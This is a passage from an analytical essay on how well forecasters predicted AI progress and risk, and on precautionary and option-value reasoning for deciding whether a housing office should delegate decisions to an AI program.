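| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

On these four questions, both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Some of the experts' advantage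 on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect change, which would make it weaker support for their higher estimates of catastrophe. However, the experts in each field were different people.

The institute also tested whether people's accuracy on short-range questions correlated with their views about long-range risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The test used only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so it could have missed a modest relationship. But for now, the Olympiad result doesn't help anyone choose between 2% and 12%.

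Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than its individual members by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Slow harms also change little in most years, so a forecaster who always predicts "no noticeable deskilling this year" could build up an excellent record and still miss the eventual loss of skill.

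### Forecasts of capability since 2024

Later forecasts of AI capability were also mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

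The largest forecasting error was about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast that received a Brier score of 0.86.

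Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median was 20 points too low only on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an unusually fast route to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

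Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, even though anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0 to 100. For an office deciding how much protection to buy, a range that is too narrow can do more damage than a central estimate that is somewhat off, because the office will skip precautions against anything outside the range.

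### What a time horizon measures

Many recent forecasts use a measure from METR, the evaluator mentioned earlier. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' results. In simplified form the curve is

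chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. For an organisation that will not review the agent's work, the five-minute figure matters more than the eight-hour one. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

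METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons, the length of task that AI agents can complete at a given success rate, had doubled every four months in METR's original plot. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially now that METR has added much longer tasks. Models did worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Forecasters had expected slower growth on software tasks. Todd notes that most of them thought the horizon at an 80% success rate would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but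 it reached three hours in April.

The rate of growth seems more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error of plausible size would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

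METR warns that a horizon of eight hours does not mean an agent can do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks are well specified and need little background knowledge, and agents do worse on messier ones. The difference may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A forecaster could therefore predict METR's next measurement exactly and still badly misjudge what an agent will be able to do in a housing office.

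### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) are harder to check because AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, but that too few forecasts had known outcomes to show whether any method was reliable.

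The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the forecasting method does. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart, though a machine better than people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to automation also needing organisations to adopt the machines. They also report that framing a question differently, with the same definition, can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

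They advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do with wars that may never come, and to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. One of their examples is an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. This is sensible advice for a decision about delegation, because the office needs to know what to do in each case more than it needs a date. But a trigger based on capability will not show whether officers are losing their judgement, so the office needs a separate trigger for that.

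### What agreement among experts shows

When outcomes aren't yet known, researchers often ask experts and report where they agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, covering 24 kinds of risk. For each risk within their expertise, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments carried on as before. With practical, cost-effective precautions, it estimated that five risks would stay above 10% and none would fall below 5%.

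These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030. Much of the difference comes from how the two defined a catastrophe. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, whereas the panel could count a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion (which a single severe hurricane can cause), or comparable damage to things like democracy.

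The panel rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the most severe risks. Loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual disempowerment, was not among these five, nor among the five that experts most often chose as their main concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but 8th by concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been drawn to prominent risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale leaves out something they care about. The ratings also covered only five years, which puts slow harms at a disadvantage. If officers take eight years to lose their judgement, most of that loss falls outside this period, so a low rank is weak evidence that the loss would be small.

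Agreement would be good evidence of accuracy if each expert made independent mistakes, because the mistakes would then largely cancel out. Suppose each of n experts is typically off by s percentage points, and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of their answers is then typically off by

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 272 experts were each typically off by 10 points and their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by about 0.6 points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be off by about 7.1 points, and ten times as many experts would hardly reduce that. Experts on AI read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, and some chose the field because the risks already worried them. Showing them one another's answers can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also make their errors more alike.

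The panel's average probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The true probability could lie well outside it, and Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was large enough to estimate the median opinion quite precisely, yet that median was wrong by nearly three decades. Pooling opinions did help in the 2022 tournament, so many experts are usually better than one. But without outcomes, nobody can tell how much of the experts' error is shared.

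### Why forecasts of slow harm mostly go unscored

Forecasts of AI capability can fail quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions about the year's progress in AI. By February, the predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* on Planned Obsolescence. Such early failures are useful because they let forecasters correct their methods while the question still matters. Todd also found two mistakes in the early forecasts, corrected them by the end of 2025, and reports better results since.

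Someone who forecasts harms from AI five years ahead gets one result in the time that forecasting capability every three months gives 20. Philip Tetlock pioneered forecasting tournaments, but in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) he and his coauthors considered them poorly suited to extreme long-run risks, both because results come so slowly and because it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome.

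It can also be hard to tell whether delegation caused a harm. If officers in 2031 judge difficult cases worse than they do today, the program may be responsible, or the office may have cut pay and lost its best people. A useful forecast would therefore predict both what happens if the office delegates and what happens if it does not, though only one of these predictions can ever be checked. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that forecasts rarely show decision-makers how much their own choices would change the odds.

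Better forecasters may not remove this difficulty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds, including conditional questions. AI could make long-range forecasts much cheaper before anyone knows whether those forecasts are accurate.

A ministry could set up a trial to score some of these forecasts. It could choose at random which of 40 districts delegate their decisions, and ask forecasters to predict the difference between the two groups. Each year it could also ask them how many difficult cases officers will judge correctly without the program, or how many days an office will need to restore normal service by hand. The results would be available within 12 months and would help the ministry decide which forecasters to trust for the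 next year. Forecasts of whether these indicators lead to lasting harm would still go unscored for a long time.

Forecasting tournaments can only include questions that someone thought to ask, so their scores also don't cover harms that nobody has named. Of the three senses of anticipating a harm, the scores test estimates of its probability and sometimes its timing.

### Whether underestimating capability means underestimating harm

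People who underestimated the pace of AI progress may also have underestimated its risks, though this record does not prove that they did. Organisations can delegate only what machines are able to do, so faster progress lets them delegate more decisions sooner and gives supervisors and regulators less time to adapt. The superforecasters who gave AI catastrophe a low probability may have done so partly because they expected slow progress.

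But harm depends on more than capability. A better program can leave tenants worse off if officers check it less or if the office hands over more decisions. Suppose a program makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and officers catch half of the errors. Then 1,000 wrong decisions take effect. A better program with half the error rate reduces that number to 500. If the office responds by handing over 300,000 decisions, the number rises to 1,500, even though officers still catch half of the errors. The same surprise about capability can therefore come with less harm or more, depending on how the office responds, which a FrontierMath score does not measure.

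Todd notes that most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Such effects have not appeared, apparently because organisations take time to change how they work. Forecasters can therefore misjudge what AI can do and still be right about its effects. However, this delay may end, and employment is a poor proxy for lost skill or wrongly stopped payments.

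The inference works best for timing. Suppose someone expected programs to become good enough for the hardest housing cases in 2032, and officers to lose their judgement over the following eight years. If programs reach that level in 2027 and offices adopt them immediately, officers would lose that judgement by 2035 instead of 2040. Offices would have five fewer years to start measuring it, though the programs' early arrival is no reason to expect it to fade faster or further.

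## Whether ignorance is a reason for caution

Forecasters cannot yet give reliable odds for the slow harms of full delegation, so anyone deciding about it now has to do so without those odds. The best-known proposal for making such decisions is the precautionary principle, whose weak and strong forms would affect a housing office very differently.

### The weak and strong forms

The weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

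By this reasoning, a manager at the housing office could not reject monthly tests of officers' unaided judgement merely because nobody has proved that officers lose their skill. But the tests would have to be worth their cost, and the office would still have to decide whether to delegate at all.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the weak form of the precautionary principle trivial because everyone already complies with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* disagrees, citing many cases in which people used the lack of proof to argue against regulation. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the weak form rules out any decision method that requires probabilities. In practice, an office that leaves deskilling out of its business case because it has no figure for the loss is in effect counting that loss as zero.

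The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. They wanted precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and they wanted those who propose an activity to prove it safe, so that the public would not have to prove it harmful. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Humanity must adopt AI safeguards before it's too late* (2026) applies this principle to developing and using AI. Maciej Kuziemski had already argued in Gulf Times' *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence* that governments should shift the burden of proof to the creators of algorithms.

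Under the strong form of the principle, the supplier of the housing program must show that delegation is safe, and the effect depends on how much proof the office requires. Defenders of the principle do not ask for certainty. A few thousand re-decided cases would be enough to show whether the program wrongly stops more payments than officers do. But slow harms appear only after years of use, so a strict standard for them amounts to a ban that prevents anyone from collecting the evidence needed to lift it.

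There is still a good reason to put some of the burden of proof on suppliers, because a firm that has to prove nothing may prefer not to look for harm. If it cannot sell its program without data on officers' skill, it will pay for the studies. The two sides could also share the burden. Opponents would offer some evidence of serious harm, and suppliers would provide information about how the program works in use.

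### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and the book *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects that the strong form of the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Nobody can prove any of the housing office's options safe, for example. If the office delegates decisions to the program, it might lose its officers' skill. If officers stay in charge, some tenants wait nine weeks for a decision and may lose their homes in the meantime. If officers approve the program's proposals, they may become complacent.

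Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they give more weight to harm from a new program than to the benefits they give up by refusing it. A newspaper is also more likely to report that a machine cut off a family's rent assistance than that an officer did.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that few people hold the version Sunstein attacks, that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Steel replies by requiring proportionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in two parts. A precaution must not be one that the same rule would recommend against (consistency), and people should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test (efficiency). People applying the rule first decide which harm they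 want to prevent, then use the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule doesn't contradict itself.

Suppose the office wants to prevent large numbers of tenants from wrongly losing their rent money. If any imaginable threat called for a precaution, the office would have to refuse to delegate, because officers might lose their judgement, and also refuse to rely on officers, because they might all resign. It therefore counts only threats with a known mechanism and some supporting data. Deskilling meets this standard, although the evidence is mixed, and so do the errors and delays of human officers, which the office has measured. If officers make more mistakes than the program, a ban on delegation fails the consistency test. Delegating while keeping a fallback could pass. On efficiency grounds, the office would then keep the eight experienced officers needed to run the service without the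 program, rather than all 20.

This avoids paralysis, but it makes the principle look much like an ordinary comparison of harms, except mainly that it doesn't require probabilities.

### Guarding against the worst case

Sunstein (2005) also proposes a narrower rule in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*. He recommends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks whose odds are unknown. In such cases, regulators might do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and with the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second seems clearly better.

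Gardiner, following John Rawls, would use maximin only when reliable odds are unavailable, the alternatives could turn out unacceptably badly, the threat is realistic, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.

The last condition is hard to meet in the housing office. The table gives invented ten-year results, in millions of pounds relative to keeping officers in charge. "Regret" is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances.

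| Option | No slow harm | Slow harm | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep officers in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Delegate fully without a fallback | +10 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Delegate fully with a fallback | +7 | −5 | −5 | 5 |

Under maximin, the best choice is to keep officers in charge. Under minimax regret, it is the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is delegating with a fallback. Neither rule supports delegating without a fallback. Some economists prefer minimax regret because it counts lost benefits, while the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case. By Gardiner's conditions, maximin is too cautious here, because £7 million matters to tenants and the worst result with a fallback is bearable.

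Maximin fits a society-wide loss of control better, since that outcome would be unacceptable and nobody has reliable odds for it. But people dispute whether it is realistic, and they would certainly care about the gains they gave up to prevent it. Sunstein (2024) warns in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society could also spend so much on preventing one possible catastrophe that it had nothing left for a less severe but still terrible hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. Sunstein notes that earlier writers' examples for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly dated.

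Even so, Sunstein accepts strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be unwise. For delegation, that supports a national limit on how many offices may give up their fallback more than a ban on delegating in any one office.

### Safety through trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. If people must prove that something is safe before trying it, they avoid some mistakes but also lose what they would have learned from them, including how to prevent other dangers.

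Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a technology whose harm people can discover only through use. Let μ be the prior probability that the technology is harmful, meaning the probability before anyone uses it, and let I be the share of the economy that then uses it. If no harm appears, the posterior probability, which takes this new evidence into account, is

μ(1 − I)/(1 − μI)

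If the technology initially has a 40% probability of being harmful and half the economy uses it without visible harm, that probability falls to 25%. If the whole economy uses it without visible harm, the probability falls to zero, and if nobody uses it, the probability stays at 40%. Gans finds that making people pay for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting the technology beforehand.

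The formula suits harms that appear quickly. For slow ones, it should replace I with the chance that the harm, if real, would have appeared by now. If officers take eight years to lose their judgement, that chance is close to zero after one year, even if every office in the country has delegated, so the probability of harm stays near 40%. The model also leaves out entrenchment, because firms in it can switch technologies freely from one period to the next.

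Trial and error works only if people can detect their errors and recover from them. Wrongly stopped payments usually meet both conditions, because tenants complain and the office can pay them back, unless a tenant has already lost a home. Loss of skill meets them if one district delegates, tests its officers regularly and can borrow staff from its neighbours, but not if every district delegates in the same year.

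Wildavsky's argument gives some support to keeping a fallback. He valued resilience, the ability to recover from dangers nobody predicted, and an office without a fallback is less resilient. The case for trial and error is therefore strongest when there are many small, varied trials, and much weaker when a whole country adopts one program at once.

### How often alarms are false

Precaution would be a poor policy if most alarms turned out to be false. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had alleged that regulators overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

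| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 |
| Regulators had never acted | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| The alarm was false | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, a maize disease and swine flu. In the swine flu case, the precaution was a large intervention with risks of its own. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the entire population against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then, 107 cases and six deaths had been reported, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

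The 88 cases came from critics' lists, most of them from a few publications, and were not a sample of all precautionary rules, so finding four false alarms among them does not mean that about 5% of such rules are false alarms. Critics presumably chose their most persuasive examples, which makes it more striking that so few were false alarms. But they could list only the cases they knew about, so the lists leave out useful products that nobody developed because of a rule.

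The classification is also open to doubt. It is rarely possible to prove that something is harmless, and Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If all 32 undecided cases were harmless, there could be up to 36 false alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for counting highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

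The review is good evidence against the claim that regulators' best-known alarms were mostly false, but it cannot show how often warnings about delegation will be false. Its finding about alternatives is more useful here. The false alarm about irradiated food had little effect on consumers because producers could keep food safe in other ways, such as better hygiene. Similarly, a false alarm about the housing program would do little harm if officers could decide nearly as well without it.

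### Unknown benefits and unknown harms

If the office knew nothing about the long-run effects of delegation, it would have no more reason to expect unknown harms than unknown benefits. Ten years of consistent decisions might, for example, expose a flaw in housing law that no officer had noticed. Keeping officers in charge could also have effects nobody has thought of. In AEI's *Regulating AI*, Bronwyn Howell argues more generally that when the effects of AI are completely uncertain, precautions may block something beneficial or guard against something harmless.

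Unknown harms and benefits can't be assumed to cancel out. People with no information sometimes treat all possibilities as equally likely, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. The resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. With one kind of good surprise and one kind of bad surprise, the probability of a bad one is 50%. Splitting the bad surprises into two kinds raises it to 67%, although nothing new has been learned. The symmetry objection requires only the weaker claim that pure ignorance favours neither side, which seems right, so an argument for caution has to add something that distinguishes the harms from the benefits.

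Ignorance may be a reason for caution when delegation is hard to reverse. If an office can easily undo delegation, ignorance is a reason to try it, because the office can keep the good surprises and stop the bad ones. If it can't, the bad surprises stay, whereas waiting mostly postpones the benefits. Formal models of irreversible choices can measure this advantage of waiting. How easily an office can reverse delegation depends on what it has kept. An office whose officers keep practising assessment can go back, while one that has closed its assessment team may not be able to. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a tenant is evicted before an officer reaches the claim.

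A known mechanism of harm also gives a reason to favor caution. People have identified several for delegation, including complacency, deskilling and many copies of one model failing at once. However, anyone who cites these mechanisms is arguing from knowledge, and has to weigh them against known benefits such as faster decisions. The mechanisms also justify a narrower kind of caution. The risk of deskilling is a reason to give officers regular practice without the program, but not to fear other effects that nobody can name.

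A third way to break the tie is for the office to hold back only some decisions and delegate the rest, so that waiting does less harm. Suppose the program would approve 9,000 of 10,000 claims and refuse 1,000. If it can approve claims on its own but must pass every proposed refusal to an officer, nine in ten households still get an answer the same day. A wrong approval costs the office money, which usually does less harm than wrongly denying a family its rent. Officers also keep in practice on the cases most likely to be difficult. The office would still need to check a sample of approvals, since applicants might learn what the program accepts.

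Full delegation therefore supplies all three tie-breakers in some circumstances, but none of them follows from ignorance itself.

### The cost of keeping humans in charge

Where machines decide better than people, one harm of caution is that people go on making avoidable mistakes. Even a small improvement is valuable when people make a decision very often. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, which means about 33,000 deaths at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. If driverless cars had a death rate 10% lower, replacing all human drivers would save about 3,300 lives a year. A delay would lead to fewer extra deaths than that at first, because replacing so many cars would take years.

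Human decisions aren't always worse than a machine's. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when a person was involved as when the program decided alone.

If a housing office has its officers and its program decide the same cases independently, it can find out within months which makes more mistakes. It should also test officers working with the program, who may do better than either alone. The losses from delaying delegation are easier to measure than slow harms from delegating, so an office that counts only what it can measure will tend to delegate too readily. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings* described a similar imbalance, in which the costs of preventing a hazard are usually tangible and often short-term, while the costs of failing to act are less tangible and usually come later.

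A break-even calculation can bring the unmeasured harm back into the decision. Sunstein recommends this method when people can put limits on the possible costs and benefits but cannot assign odds within them. Waiting is better than delegating if bT is less than pH, so the probability p that waiting prevents the harm must be greater than

bT/H

Suppose a year of delegation is worth £1 million (b), the office would wait two years (T), and estimates of the long-run harm (H) range from £10 million to £40 million. The break-even probability is then between 5% and 20%. The office should wait if p is clearly above 20% and delegate if it is clearly below 5%. It needs a better estimate only if p is in between.

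Here p is the probability that waiting prevents the harm, which may be much lower than the probability that delegation causes it. If the office carries on as before for the two years and then delegates as first planned, p is close to zero, however likely the harm is. But p could be much higher if the office uses the time to test officers' unaided judgement, run a trial in one district and train people who could take over.

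## What models say about how fast to hand over decisions

The break-even rule compares what an office loses by waiting with the harm that waiting prevents, but it leaves out the value of what the office learns while it waits. Economists have studied that value since the 1970s, and a few have recently applied the idea to AI. Their models reach different conclusions about whether to adopt AI slowly or quickly, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

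### What waiting is worth

Two papers started this work. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both showed that if people cannot undo a step and will later learn more about its effects, keeping the choice open has a value, called option value, that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

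In the invented figures used earlier, full delegation without a fallback gains the housing office £10 million over ten years if there is no slow harm, and loses it £40 million if there is. Suppose the chance of slow harm is 15%. If the office waits two years, only eight years remain, so the possible gain and loss both shrink by a fifth.

| Choice | Average result, £ million |
|---|---|
| Delegate now | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 |
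| Wait two years, learn whether the harm is real, then choose | 0.85 × 8 + 0.15 × 0 = 6.8 |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then delegate | 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 32 = 2.0 |

Delegating now has a positive average result, but waiting and learning is worth £4.3 million more, because the office can then leave decisions with its officers if the harm turns out to be real. This calculation does not assume that the office dislikes risk. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) also shows that this reason for delay is separate from risk aversion.

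In the third row, the office learns nothing, so waiting costs £0.5 million and brings no benefit. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance. With these figures, however, even fairly weak research makes waiting better than delegating now, as long as two years of study have more than about a 10% chance of detecting a real harm.

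The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that grow in proportion to investment. Later theorists found exceptions when people can choose how much to invest, as an office can. Narain and colleagues argue that these exceptions are special cases and probably don't matter much in practice.

Leaving out option value may still matter less than other errors in the calculation. The OECD manual describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the price people put on giving up a year of learning was more than three-quarters of what they would pay for cleaner water. According to the manual, there are too few studies to say which result is more typical.

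Acting and waiting can also both have irreversible effects. The manual's example is climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions and can't reverse the warming that occurs if they wait. The housing office likewise has to count the evictions that would happen in the meantime before it concludes that waiting keeps its options open.

### A disaster that may never come

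Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which they call a "disaster". Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harm learning.

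People learn by watching whether the disaster happens. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that one is coming, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were. After t years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come is

μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

With μ₀ at 20% and λ at 5% a year, this falls to 13% after ten years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

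A sector should switch once the gain from using the new technology now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. In the form used for their numerical illustration, the rule is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (k − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. η is the probability that a sector can't switch back, ρ is the discount rate, and k is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of the sector's output. The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster arrives and the sector can't switch back, and the brackets contain the total permanent loss that would follow, which is the old technology's output plus the net damage done by the new one.

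Sectors with low damage switch to the new technology first, and the others follow as μ falls and the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper illustrates this with the following inputs.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial chance that a disaster is coming | 20% |
| Average time until it arrives, if it is coming | 20 years |
| Chance that a sector using the technology can't switch back | 50% |
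| Yearly damage in a trapped sector | 1 to 5 times its output |
| Discount rate | 4% |
| Growth with the old technology | 2% |
| Growth with the new technology | 2.6% or 3.8% |

It takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt the technology that grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years for the one that grows at 3.8%. The formula also gives the dates in between:

| Share of sectors that have switched | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
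|---|---|---|
| The first ones | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption starts late and then speeds up. At 2.6% growth, the first half of the sectors take 17 years to switch and the second half take eight.

These dates are not forecasts or recommendations. The growth rates come from a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey. The 20% initial probability is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman wanted to include lesser disasters too. The dates depend heavily on this probability. At 2.6% growth, lowering it to 5% would bring full adoption forward to about year 24, and raising it to 50% would delay full adoption to about year 64.

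### Why a faster-growing technology might spread more slowly

In the model, people should take longer to adopt a better technology, partly because damage is proportional to what the technology can do, so faster growth means a worse disaster. For example, a program that writes more convincing text also writes more convincing lies.

The other reason is discounting. At a discount rate ρ, losses that start at £1 a year and grow at rate g are worth £1/(ρ − g) today. If ρ is 4%, that is £71 when the losses grow at 2.6% and £500 when they grow at 3.8%. Being stuck with the faster technology is therefore about seven times as bad for the same starting loss. Its benefits also stretch far into the future, so missing the first few years of them makes little difference to the total.

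Much of this effect comes from setting the growth rate, 3.8%, so close to the discount rate, 4%. If the discount rate is 5% and everything else stays the same, the faster technology is fully adopted first, after about 32 years compared with about 36 for the slower one. The paradox is a real possibility, but a government shouldn't slow down adoption because of it without checking whether it occurs at that government's own growth and discount rates.

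The results depend just as much on the assumption that damage grows with capability. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume instead that damage stays fixed as the technology improves. Adoption is then much faster, and faster growth in the technology speeds it up. They think damage that grows with capability better fits many of the feared harms of AI. That is plausible for cyberattacks but less obvious for a housing program. A more capable program would probably stop fewer payments by mistake, but it might also lead the office to close its assessment team sooner.

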